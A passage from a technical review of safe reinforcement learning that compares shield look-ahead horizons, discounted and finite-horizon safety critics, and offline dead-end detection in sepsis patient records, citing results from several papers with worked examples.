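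Other parts of the design push the estimate up. Falls become rare as the robot improves, so Ju and colleagues keep old examples and draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe ones. If 5% of all states precede a fall, this sampling alone would turn a true risk of 1% into a prediction of about 43%. They also train five critics and give more weight to the pessimistic ones. The resulting estimate is useful as a warning score, but a designer can't treat a limit on the score as the same limit on finite-horizon risk.

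When a proposed action would lower the safety score too quickly, a shield makes the smallest correction that it calculates will prevent this. Ju and colleagues compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, with five training runs for each. The robot makes 50 decisions per second, so these horizons last 0.02, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second. The robot learned on flat ground, and the tests added uneven ground, random errors in its actions and shoves of double strength. They measured the share of runs that succeeded and the average reward.

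All four horizons did better than no shield. With a one-step horizon, the robot tended to fail more as the disturbances became more frequent. The 25-step critic had the best or nearly the best success rate across a wide range of conditions, especially with shoves and on uneven ground. The 50-step critic earned less reward, and in some conditions the robot also succeeded less often. Ju and colleagues plot the success rates as curves without stating the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

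They attribute the decline at 50 steps to noisier labels, a tendency to learn peculiarities of the training conditions, and excessive caution. Caution can grow with the window. For example, if random shoves have a 2% chance of knocking the robot over at each step, whatever it does, the risk of a fall is 18% within 10 steps, 40% within 25 and 64% within 50. With a long window, a shield that intervenes at a fixed level of risk could therefore intervene during ordinary walking, which would slow the robot down and might unbalance it.

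Half a second, or 25 steps, is at best a rough optimum. Ju and colleagues tested only four values, so the true best could be anywhere between 10 and 50 steps, and they chose 25 under the same kinds of disturbance that they used for their main results. Their list of settings also gives *H* as 5, which conflicts with the text. The value of 25 is more plausible because the critic's warnings came on average 30 steps before a fall on flat ground and 25 steps before one on uneven ground, which would be surprising for a critic trained on a five-step window.

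Earlier warnings came with more false alarms. Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor whose training labels mark only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. SafeFall gave 12 steps of warning on flat ground and 17 on uneven ground. It missed 17% of unsafe runs on flat ground and 25% on uneven ground, while the new critic missed 8% and 18%. SafeFall raised false alarms in under 2% of safe runs, compared with 6 to 7% for the new critic. These figures are only a rough guide because they don't match the overall accuracy of 55 to 62% that Ju and colleagues report for the two predictors.

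### Model error on simulated control tasks

A longer look-ahead can also increase the number of violations. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) found this in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* when they tested a shield called SPICE on ten simulated control tasks. SPICE learns to predict one step ahead, then approximates this prediction with a linear formula and a bound on its error. A *weakest precondition* is the least restrictive condition on the present that guarantees a later result. SPICE starts from the requirement that all states through step *H* are safe and works backwards to a condition on the next *H* actions. It then takes the permitted first action closest to the one the agent proposed.

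In their example, a car is travelling at 0.9 with a speed limit of 1. An acceleration of *a* changes the speed by 0.1*a* per step, and an unknown error of up to 0.01 per step comes on top. To stay within the limit for two steps whatever the errors, the car must satisfy

$$0.91+0.1a_0\le 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.92+0.1a_0+0.1a_1\le 1 .$$

Each further step adds 0.01 to the left-hand side. With a horizon of 10, the allowance for error uses up the whole gap between the car's speed and the limit, so the plan can't include any net acceleration.

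If the road also had a minimum speed of 0.8, no plan longer than 10 steps would pass SPICE's check. After 11 steps, the possible speeds would span 0.22, while the permitted range is 0.2. The car might still be safe, because a driver can correct each small error as it appears. The check fixes all the actions in advance, so it doesn't account for these corrections.

Anderson and colleagues varied the horizon on all ten tasks and counted violations during training. With a one-step horizon, safety was poor on most tasks because the agent could easily reach a state with no safe action left. On a task in which a robot moves around an obstacle, violations fell steadily as the horizon grew. Violations rose again at very long horizons on three other tasks: adaptive cruise control, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and driving in two dimensions with noise.

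They attribute this to errors that accumulate until no sequence of actions satisfies the condition. SPICE then switches to a simple backup controller, which can't always keep the system safe. The explanation is plausible, but they don't report how often the backup took over. They chose five steps for all tasks. Their worked examples use steps of 0.1 time units, so five steps would last half a second if the unit is a second.

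A five-step look-ahead may have been too short for some tasks. On three of the ten tasks, a version with a learned long-term safety critic had fewer violations than SPICE. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation may have been too crude, or that the violations may have come too late for a five-step check.

### Computing cost in two games

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) measures how long a shield takes to calculate the risk of each move in a two-player version of Snake. Each snake moves through corridors and loses if it collides. While its snake is in one corridor, the shield analyses the choices at the next junction, accounting for every route the opponent might take. The horizon is the number of moves the shield looks ahead from that junction.

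One experiment timed 200 calculations with horizons from 10 to 29 moves. Up to 17 moves, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 moves, the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three. Near 30 moves, the average was above 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes. If the slowest time tripled every three moves, as these figures roughly suggest, a 50-move look-ahead could take about two days per decision.

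This experiment shows how a longer horizon increases computation time, but not whether it improves play, because Könighofer and colleagues tested actual play only with a horizon of 15. With that horizon, the learning snake never lost through a collision. After training it won about 96% of games, compared with 54% without a shield. A shorter horizon might have done just as well. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a factory where each robot task takes minutes would leave time for a longer calculation, so the practical limit on the horizon depends on the time between decisions.

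In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) measured safety as well as computational demands. Their agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid while avoiding moving ghosts, as in Pac-Man. A shield combines sensor readings with logical rules about movement to calculate how safe each action is, then makes safer actions more likely. A longer look-ahead needs a larger logical circuit and sensors for more distant cells.

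| Look-ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Time per evaluation | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 steps | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not tested | not tested |

Return and violations are both scored from 0 to 1, and violations accumulate over all of training. Extending the look-ahead from one step to two reduced violations by 21%, and adding a third step reduced them by another 12%. Return rose by 0.04 and then by 0.01. The two-step result matches Yang and colleagues' result for their one-ghost game, in which an agent without a shield scored 0.92 for violations. If the settings were the same, a one-step look-ahead reduced violations fairly little compared with no shield.

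The result for a four-step look-ahead is probably missing because it would have taken too long to compute. Training lasted 600,000 steps. With one evaluation per training step, the evaluations would take about 13 hours for a two-step look-ahead, four and a half days for three steps and 190 days for four. The experiment therefore ended while safety was still improving with longer look-aheads, and it can't show whether the improvement would have levelled off.

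The shield's two-step rules also simplify by treating every cell that a ghost could reach as dangerous and assuming that the agent stands still after its first move. A real agent would keep moving away. If longer look-aheads make the same assumptions, they will increasingly overstate the danger, so using a faster computer to look further ahead would not necessarily improve the shield.

### A longer recovery plan

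Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied a different horizon, the number of actions *n* that their shield plans ahead. In standard model predictive shielding, a backup policy takes over whenever it couldn't bring the agent to a safe stop after the proposed action, so the agent often just brakes. Their shield first searches for *n* actions that make progress and after each of which the backup could still stop the agent safely. The search maximises the reward over those *n* steps plus a learned estimate of the reward that follows.

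The task was to reach a goal surrounded by two thick, rotating walls, each with a small gap. Banerjee and colleagues compared plans of 1, 5 and 9 steps by the reward earned and by how often the shield had to intervene. The five-step agent did much better than the one-step agent on both measures. The nine-step agent reached good performance sooner than the five-step agent, but the two ended up equally good. The safety check was the same throughout, and it prevents all violations if the model is perfect, as they assume. The comparison therefore measures how well the agent recovers, not how many violations a longer safety check would catch.

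The learned estimate helps explain the plateau. Given an unlimited search, Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward lost by a recovery action is at most

$$2B\gamma^{n},$$

where *B* is the largest error in the learned estimate of later reward. As training reduces this error, the length of the plan matters less, which fits the equal final performance of the 5-step and 9-step agents. But the bound doesn't explain why one step did so badly. With γ = 0.99, going from 1 step to 5 lowers it by only 4%, as does going from 5 to 9. One possible reason is that an agent with a one-step plan rarely gets through the walls, and so never gathers the experience it needs for a good estimate.

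Banerjee and colleagues also found that longer plans took more computation. The amount of search needed grew roughly exponentially as plans lengthened from 2 to 9 steps. With a five-step plan, each intervention took about 0.4 seconds to compute.

### Separating the causes

In most of these tasks, the agent needs a few steps to brake, turn or regain its balance. Lengthening the look-ahead helps at first because it covers those steps, but extending it further adds little protection against the same dangers. The gains can therefore level off even with a perfect model and unlimited computation.

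A decline can have other causes, which a designer can test for separately. If model error is the cause, replacing the learned model with the true simulator should remove the decline. Goodall and Belardinelli limit this error by keeping the rollouts short and using a safety critic to estimate what comes after them. The main version of the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* learns the robot's risk directly from recorded falls and never simulates a chain of future states, so a decline there would have a different cause.

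As the window grows, a run provides fewer separate examples. A run of 500 steps contains 20 separate windows of 25 steps, 10 of 50 and only one of 500. A single fall produces more unsafe examples with a 50-step window than with a 25-step one, but they all describe the same fall. If a run ends without a fall, the states near its end also have no complete label, because nobody knows what would have happened next. If scarce labels cause the decline, collecting more and longer runs should reduce it.

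Excess caution can remain even when the predictions are accurate. For example, a critic may correctly predict a 64% chance that random shoves will make the agent fall, although no available action would lower that chance. In a simulator, the designer can go back to each intervention and try the agent's original action several times. If that action leads to no more falls than the shield's replacement, the intervention was unnecessary. The remedy is to compare each action's risk with that of the alternatives, as Könighofer and colleagues' shield does, instead of using a fixed threshold.

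Extra computation doesn't make a decision less safe unless the agent has to act before the answer is ready or the designer simplifies the model to speed it up. None of the experiments included all of these tests, so the explanations given for the plateaus and declines remain partly conjecture.

The best number of steps also depends on how long a step lasts. Half a second is 25 steps for Ju and colleagues' robot but would be 100 for the robot arm in Lunardi and colleagues' experiments, which used 5-millisecond steps. In games such as Snake and Pac-Man, a step is a move and has no fixed duration. A designer who copies the value 25 to another system may therefore get a look-ahead that covers a very different length of time.

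### Delays longer than the tested horizons

The longest of these horizons given in seconds is one second, and the longest given in steps is 50 steps. The dangers are mostly falls and collisions, which happen soon after the last chance to prevent them. In the repair example, a flawed machine's failure after 500 steps would be outside every horizon tested.

A plateau in the number of violations can hide failures that come later than the longest look-ahead tested. Suppose an agent without a shield commits 100 violations, 90 of them 10 steps after the last chance to prevent them and the other ten 500 steps after it. With a perfect model, a shield that looks 1 step ahead prevents none of them, one that looks 25 or 50 steps ahead prevents 90, and one that looks 500 steps ahead prevents all 100. An experimenter who tested only horizons of 1, 25 and 50 steps would count 100, 10 and 10 violations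 and might conclude that looking beyond 25 steps doesn't help. If each test run lasted only 200 steps, the late violations would never appear, and the counts would be 90, 0 and 0.

To learn how a look-ahead handles late harm, researchers would have to vary the delay as well as the horizon. They could build the repair example into a simulator, set the delay to 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and test horizons shorter and longer than each delay. The runs would have to continue well past the longest delay. Because the researchers would know which repairs were flawed, they could distinguish failures beyond the horizon from those the shield should have predicted but did not.

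## Experiments with learned long-run cost estimates

A safety critic can in principle account for violations beyond any fixed horizon, because its estimate for each state is based on its estimate for the next. Whether it learns to predict a late violation depends on the data, the information in the state and the size of its errors. In experiments, safety critics have greatly reduced violations, but mostly on tasks where harm comes quickly.

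### From the failure back to the repair

Suppose an agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s′*, where the environment records a cost *c′* and the policy chooses the next action *a′*. A simple critic then updates its estimate of discounted cost as follows:

$$\hat C(s,a)\leftarrow \hat C(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\gamma\big(c'+\hat C(s',a')\big)-\hat C(s,a)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a new target. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap the update closes. If *s′* is a violation that ends the process, the estimate for what follows is 0.

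Suppose that every quick repair leads to a failure at step 500, that all estimates start at 0 and that α is 1. In the first run, only the update at step 499 includes the failure, and it sets that step's estimate to γ. Each further run carries the cost back by one step, as a pass through the recursion does, so the estimate for the repair itself stays at 0 until the 500th run.

Smaller learning rates make this slower. In the original example, where a quick repair has a 0.2 probability of causing a failure at step *D*, the average estimate after *n* quick repairs is

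$$0.2\,\gamma^{D}\times\Pr(\text{at least } D \text{ heads in } n \text{ tosses}),$$

for a coin that lands heads with probability α. With α = 0.1 and *D* = 500, the estimate takes about 5,000 quick repairs to reach half its final value.

An agent can propagate delayed costs faster by storing its experience and learning from each step many times. If it processes a stored run backwards, a single pass can carry the cost of a failure back to the repair. It can also add up the real costs over several steps before it relies on the critic's next estimate. With 15 real steps per update, a 500-step delay needs 34 links instead of 500. An estimate from a complete episode needs no links, since it adds up the discounted costs that followed the action.

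### When the signal gets lost

A critic can learn about a late violation only if the data contain the violation, the state includes the early action's effect, and errors are small enough not to hide a signal of size γ^*D*.

Short episodes can keep the violation out of the training data. If every episode starts with a new machine and ends after 200 steps, no run contains a failure at step 500, so the critic is trained only on constraint costs of zero. Raising γ does not help, and neither does raising *H* to 500 in a finite-horizon predictor, because the training labels still come from the same runs.

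If the same machine stays in use from one episode to the next, a critic has an advantage over a label that covers only one episode. The critic can connect a record of steps 0 to 200 to later records of steps 200 to 400 and 400 to 600, as long as it treats the end of an episode as an interruption rather than the end of the process.

Joining records works only if the state distinguishes machines that had different repairs. Suppose the state includes the time since the last repair but not its type, and half of all repairs are quick. One step later, machines with quick and full repairs have the same state, so the critic gives both repairs a discounted cost of 0.1γ^*D*, although the true values are 0.2γ^*D* for a quick repair and 0 for a full one. Averaging over complete episodes would still reveal the difference, because it uses the costs that actually followed each type of repair.

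Errors matter more when the discounted cost is small. An error of at most *e* in every target can grow to *e*/(1−γ) in the final estimate. For a quick repair with a 500-step delay, the discounted cost is 0.0013 with γ = 0.99, so *e* must be below about 0.000013 to keep the final error smaller than the cost. With γ = 0.999, errors can grow ten times as much, but the discounted cost is 0.121, so *e* can be about nine times as large. A higher γ therefore helps here, despite its reputation for making critics harder to train.

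Estimates from complete episodes avoid the accumulation but are still noisy. Suppose each run also has a 5% chance of an unrelated, immediate violation that doesn't end the run. Bringing the standard error of the average down to the size of the late signal then takes about 27,500 quick repairs with γ = 0.99, compared with about five without discounting.

### A short rollout with a critic at the end

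Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding (2023) combines a 15-step rollout with a safety critic. It uses DreamerV3, an existing algorithm that learns to compress game images into a compact state and predict how that state will change. The agent has a task policy trained to maximise reward and a safe policy trained only to minimise discounted cost.

If fewer than 99% of the simulated rollouts are safe, the safe policy chooses the action. The shield judges each rollout as follows:

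1. It adds up the predicted discounted costs, with a cost of 10 for a violation.
2. It adds the lower of two critics' estimates for the rollout's final state.
3. It counts the rollout as safe if the total is below 10γ^29, which is about 9.17 for their γ of 0.997.

The threshold of 9.17 is the discounted cost of a violation that is certain to occur at step 30. The critic is trained to estimate all later costs, but the shield deliberately uses it only to extend the check from 15 steps to about 30. (The formula as printed would extend the check to step 45, because it doesn't discount the critic's estimate for the length of the rollout.) Goodall and Belardinelli also train the model to treat a violation as the end of the run. This keeps the estimate at or below 10, so that several later violations can't add up to the same estimate as a single early violation.

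The critic can replace the second half of a rollout only in some cases, because it returns an average over possible futures. Suppose a hidden flaw has a 20% chance of causing a failure at step 20. With full 30-step rollouts, about one in five contains the failure, and the shield rejects the action. With 15-step rollouts, the critic returns about 2 at the end of each, far below the threshold of 9.17, so every rollout counts as safe. The 15-step rollouts work with the critic if the model's state already shows by step 15 which machines will fail. The critic then returns nearly 10 for one rollout in five, and the shield rejects the action.

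Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on five Atari games with safety rules, such as not crashing the car in Enduro. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and counted violations throughout training. The comparison included DreamerV3 without a shield and a version with a Lagrangian penalty.

| Game | No shield | Lagrangian penalty | Shield | Reduction from no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
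| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 21% |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 45% |

The shielded agent's best scores roughly matched or exceeded the unshielded agent's. In Seaquest, its best score was 145,550, compared with 4,860 for the unshielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that safety and reward go together in these games, which need not be true elsewhere. In Enduro, two older algorithms with no safety mechanism committed fewer violations than the shielded agent, and Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain why.

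These are large reductions, but each figure comes from a single training run. The experiments also didn't include a shield without critics, so the critics' contribution is unknown. Seaquest has the most obvious slow danger, since the player's submarine gradually runs out of oxygen, but its count also includes enemy hits and surfacing without a rescued diver, so it doesn't show whether the critics helped the agent surface in time.

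### Remembering failures and limiting the tail

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rely on a learned long-run estimate without any rollout. Their *feasibility value function* is

$$V_F^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\max\big(k(s_t),0\big)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big],$$

where *k*(*s*) is positive in an unsafe state and measures how badly the state violates the constraint. For a robot arm that plays air hockey, it could be the distance by which the mallet overshoots the edge of the table. The function is a discounted cost that takes the size of violations into account, and the process continues after a violation so that the robot can return to safety.

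The critic learns both the mean and the standard deviation of the future cost by bootstrapping. ATACOM, an existing control method, then uses the robot's equations of motion to turn each proposed action into one that respects the learned constraint.

As an agent becomes safer, new experience pushes old failures out of its limited memory, and the critic may start to underestimate long-run cost. Günster and colleagues therefore keep a smaller, separate store of unsafe steps and draw part of every training batch from it. This helps keep failures in the data, but the store contains only the steps at which the agent violates the constraint. In the repair example, it would keep the failure at step 500 but none of the 499 normal steps that connect it to the repair. Those steps would eventually disappear from the main memory once the agent stopped making quick repairs.

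The constraint applies to the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst outcomes. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of the worst 10% is about μ + 1.755σ. This measure gives more weight to rare, costly outcomes than the mean does, but it doesn't correct for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.0066. A quick repair has a 0.2 probability of failure, so its mean discounted cost is 0.0013. The true average of its worst 10% of outcomes is 0.0066, which removes the effect of the probability but not of the delay.

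In the experiments, the measure was often close to the mean. Two of the three tasks used an "accepted risk" of 0.9, which by the paper's definition appears to mean averaging over the worst 90% of outcomes. The third used the worst half.

The algorithm adjusts the limit δ on this measure automatically. A limit of 0 is impractical because the network's predicted mean is always above 0 and such a strict limit would prevent exploration. After each episode, the algorithm compares the discounted cost that followed each state with a budget. It lowers δ if the cost was above the budget and raises it if the cost was below. This is sensible if episodes include the harm, but if failures come after the episode, the measured cost is 0 and the algorithm relaxes the limit.

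Günster and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 25 training runs for each method, and reported the results as curves. In the first task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a target. Their method learned faster than most of the other safe methods and had small violations. In the second, a mobile robot had to avoid another robot with a moving arm. Their method was clearly the best on both safety and performance, and the only one that learned to move actively out of the way.

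In air hockey, their agent was safer than the other learned methods but learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. It often failed to properly hit pucks near the edge of the table because it could not do so safely. Fixed values of δ worked less well in this task. High values led to more violations, and low values restricted exploration so much that the critic took longer to learn what was safe.

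The budget still has to be chosen carefully. On the cart task, the main results used a budget of 40 for the proposed method and 5 for the others. With a budget of 5 or 0.1, the proposed method's agent only balanced the pole at the starting position. The method reduces violations in these tasks, but the experiments don't separate the effects of the long-run estimate, the failure store and the robot's known equations of motion.

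### Predicting an episode limit with discounted costs

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, measured how well discounted critics predict the effect of a policy update on the undiscounted cost of an episode. The standard prediction for a new policy π′ is

$$J(\pi')\approx J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\bigg].$$

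*J* is a policy's total cost. The *advantage* *A* is the extra discounted cost of an action compared with the old policy's average in the same state. The ratio adjusts for how much more often the new policy takes the action, and the average covers the states the old policy visits and the actions it takes.

Discounting can give the predicted change in cost the wrong sign. Suppose an update removes a violation at step 5 of a 100-step episode but adds two at step 95. The undiscounted total cost rises by 1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total falls by about 0.18, so the update appears to make the agent safer.

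In the simplest test by Dai and colleagues, an agent moved along a line for 100 steps, and its cost at each step depended on its position. After small policy updates of a fixed size, they divided the error in the predicted change in cost by the actual change. The discounted method's ratio exceeded 1, so its predictions were less accurate than predicting no change. Their alternative, which differentiates through the simulator to calculate the effect of a small policy change, had much smaller errors.

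Another test by Dai and colleagues suggests that discounting does not explain the whole difference. They tried an undiscounted estimate based on complete sampled episodes. In one set of updates, its average error ratio rose from 0.34 for one-step episodes to about 3 for 10 steps and 36 for 100 steps. The ratio for the simulator-based method was about 0.001 at 100 steps. They explain that the sampled estimate does not use the simulator's derivatives, so it does not account for how an early change in behaviour alters the states that the agent visits later. The standard prediction has a similar weakness, because it averages over states that the old policy visits.

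The full algorithm also did better on four simulated control tasks with limits on position or velocity. Close to the limit, between 4% and 14% of its updates violated the constraint, depending on the task, compared with 6% to 31% for the best conventional algorithm. The new method needs a differentiable simulator or a learned model to replace it.

The algorithm still uses a critic. It divides each episode into short windows and bootstraps from the end of each one, but its critic doesn't discount and takes the current time step as an input. If *T* is the length of the episode, the recursion for cost is

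$$V(s,t)=c(s)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(s',t+1)\big],\qquad V(\cdot,T)=0 .$$

For a quick repair at the start of an episode, this estimate is 0.2 whether the failure comes after 10 steps or 500, as long as it comes before the episode ends. Bootstrapping therefore doesn't require a discount if the task has a fixed end. The data must still include the failure, the state must still record the repair, and the estimate leaves out anything after step *T*.

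### Complete episodes compared with a critic

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared two versions of an algorithm that aims for policies with no violations. One version estimates advantages from complete episodes, and the other uses learned critics. Both discount with γ = 0.99. In each version, every update must achieve at least a fixed share β of the largest cost reduction available within a small step, and can use the remaining freedom to increase reward.

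The table gives the share of episodes without any violation, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Complete episodes, β = 0.75 | Critic, β = 0.75 | Critic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Point Goal | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Car Circle | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the two Goal tasks, a robot has to reach a target without touching hazards. With β = 0.75, using complete episodes led to clearly safer policies than using the critic, but the critic version earned more reward. On Car Goal, the critic version's average reward, with unsafe episodes counted as 0, was 5.9, compared with 1.4 for complete episodes. Raising β to 0.8 gave the critic version nearly the same safety as complete episodes and a reward of 2.3. On Car Circle and Swimmer Velocity, the differences in safety were small.

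The critic therefore seems to have shifted the balance between safety and reward while leaving high safety attainable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety critic, because the critic version appears to use critics for both reward and cost. It doesn't test discounting either, since γ was the same throughout. Wagner and colleagues prefer complete episodes mainly because they require less computation. On one task, an update took 0.26 seconds with complete episodes and 8.12 seconds with critics.

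Even when the state doesn't record the repair type, a complete episode would link a quick repair to a late failure if it lasts until the failure. But with γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps later would have less than 1% of its undiscounted weight. These tasks don't show whether that weight is enough, because they penalise the robot as soon as it touches a hazard, leaves the permitted area or goes too fast.

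### Discount factors and quick failures

Pole balancing is a common test for safety critics but a poor test of how they handle long delays. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, used a version in which a cart must also reach a goal. They report at least 100 times fewer failures during training than with established safe methods, both on this task and with a simulated walking robot.

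Their safety filter receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the system stays safe and within the region where its learned model is reliable. Leaving that region, or failing, ends the run with a penalty of 1/(1−γ). If *N* is the number of rewarded steps before that happens, the filter's expected score is

$$Q=\frac{1-2\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N}]}{1-\gamma}.$$

The score is therefore a rescaled discounted cost. Eisele and colleagues use it to calculate a lower bound on the average time to failure. With γ = 0.99, a score of 0 means an average of at least 69 steps. The highest possible score is 100, and a quick repair with a 0.2 probability of failure after 500 steps would score about 99.7. The critic would have to distinguish this score from the 100 that a full repair would get.

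The choice of γ should matter much less when a pole falls soon after the decisive mistake than when a failure comes hundreds of steps later. If the fall comes 10 steps after the mistake, its cost has a weight of 0.82 with γ = 0.98, 0.90 with γ = 0.99 and 0.95 with γ = 0.995. A critic could learn from any of these. For a failure 500 steps later, the weights are 0.00004, 0.0066 and 0.082. If a pole-balancing experiment found no difference between these discount factors, quick failures could plausibly explain it, and the result would be weak evidence about a machine that fails 500 steps after its repair.

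### An experiment that varies the delay

None of these studies compares finite-horizon and discounted estimates on the same task while varying the delay between an action and the violation it causes. Researchers could do this with the simulated repair task proposed for testing look-aheads. At each delay, they could train both estimators on the same records and measure how often each ranks the full repair as safer. They could also include an average over complete episodes and an undiscounted critic that takes the time step as input.

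Changing one condition at a time would help identify the cause of an error. If longer episodes correct it, the original data did not contain the failure. If adding the repair type to the state helps the critic, the state was missing information. If the critic improves only when γ rises, the discounted signal was probably too small for it to learn.

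## Hospital records: linking a treatment to a later death

Researchers can't control the delay between a treatment and the harm it causes in a hospital, as they can in a simulator. A patient in intensive care may receive fluids, blood-pressure drugs and sedatives for days, and a dose on the first day may contribute to a death many decisions later. Researchers can't test risky doses on patients, so they use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a fixed set of past decisions and outcomes. A common subject is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and treatment can make the patient worse. Tube feeding poses a similar problem. *DeepEN* (2025), a method for choosing a patient's calories, protein and fluids, must account for slow effects on the body and sparse long-term outcomes.

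### The lowest achievable risk of death

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. They define a *medical dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. One network estimates the risk of death and another the chance of recovery. Both receive their only signal at the end of the stay, without discounting: −1 for a death in the first network and +1 for a recovery in the second.

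Fatemi and colleagues prove that the ideal death estimate *D*(*s*, *a*), without its minus sign, is the minimum probability of death after treatment *a* in state *s*. Each stay adds up to 1 if the patient dies and 0 if they recover, so the average over stays is a probability. It is a minimum because it is calculated as if the patient gets the best available treatment at every later step, like the lowest lifetime risk that Jansen and colleagues' shield calculates for each action.

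The estimate is the sum of the chances of immediate death, of entering a dead-end, and of dying later despite the best care. In a dead-end, every treatment has an estimate of 1. Suppose a treatment kills 2% of patients at once, sends 10% into a dead-end, and leaves the other 88% with a 5% risk of later death even with the best care. Its estimate is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.164.

The study's safety rule caps the probability of choosing a treatment at 1 − *D*(*s*, *a*). In the repair example, the quick repair has an estimate of 0.2 at any delay, so the agent can choose it up to 80% of the time. A 0.05 limit on lifetime risk is much stricter and caps it at 25%.

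Every stay ends in death or recovery, so the maximum chance of recovery is 1 minus the minimum risk of death. The second network would be redundant if the estimates were perfect, but in practice it is a check on the first network's errors.

### Why the estimate needs no discount

For hospital stays, undiscounted costs have a finite total and their recursion has only one solution, neither of which is guaranteed in general. The total can't exceed 1 because a patient dies at most once. The solution is unique because every stay ends, so each estimate leads to an actual outcome after finitely many steps. If stays could last forever, a plan that kept a patient in intensive care indefinitely would have a death risk of 0 and be counted as a success.

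The records in the 2021 study cover at most 72 hours per patient, or 18 four-hour steps. With γ = 0.99, a death 18 steps away would still keep 83% of its weight, but an estimate of 0.83 could mean either certain death in 72 hours or an 83% risk of immediate death. With γ = 1, a dead-end has an estimate of 1 however long the patient has left.

Discounting would do so little damage partly because the steps are coarse. With one-minute steps, 72 hours would be 4,320 steps, and a death at the end would have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁹ with γ = 0.99.

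### Warnings before death

Fatemi and colleagues used records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died, from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. Each record contains 44 measurements, and the doctors' decisions fall into 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses. Another network condensed each patient's history into a state. The researchers set aside the records of 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died for the final test.

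The researchers gave a state a red flag if one network's median estimate across the 25 treatments was at least a 25% risk of death and the other network's median was at most a 75% chance of recovery. According to the theory, they should have used the estimate for the best treatment, but they chose the median because a network can greatly overestimate how well a treatment works if that treatment is rare in its training data.

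| Time before the end of the record | Red flag among patients who died | Red flag among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 hours | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 hours | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 hours | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Red flags were therefore rare but informative. Four hours before the end, roughly 60 patients who died and eight who survived had a red flag, but 78% of the patients who died did not. Each row describes a single moment, so the share of survivors who had a red flag at some point during their stay must be at least as high as in any row. Long-lasting flags separated the groups more clearly. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for eight hours or more, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

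Fatemi and colleagues conclude that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours earlier. The evidence is weak, because a true dead-end has a death risk of 100% and the researchers used a threshold of 25%. They warn doctors not to treat a red flag as proof that a patient is beyond help.

They also compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, looking at the period around each patient's first red or yellow flag (yellow marks lower risk). Before the flag, the two groups had similar risk estimates and organ failure scores. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag. Afterwards, the survivors improved and the others declined. At the time, the networks rated other treatments as safer than the ones the doctors gave.

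The researchers argue from the similar estimates that the groups were not inherently different, and that treatment may have contributed to the deaths. But they had lined up the patients at the moment their estimates crossed the same threshold, which by itself makes the estimates similar at that point. The groups may still have differed in ways the records don't show.

### An earlier but less selective alarm

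Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) extended the method in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using hourly records of 6,188 patients with sepsis, 836 of whom died. They kept γ at 1 but estimated the whole distribution of outcomes and based the alarm on the average of the worst ones. They also added a penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments missing from the data.

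The new alarm came about ten hours earlier on average. It was also better at telling the two groups apart, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.66 for the original method on the same patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it also came earlier for survivors, by a similar amount, so part of the extra warning time reflects a more sensitive alarm.

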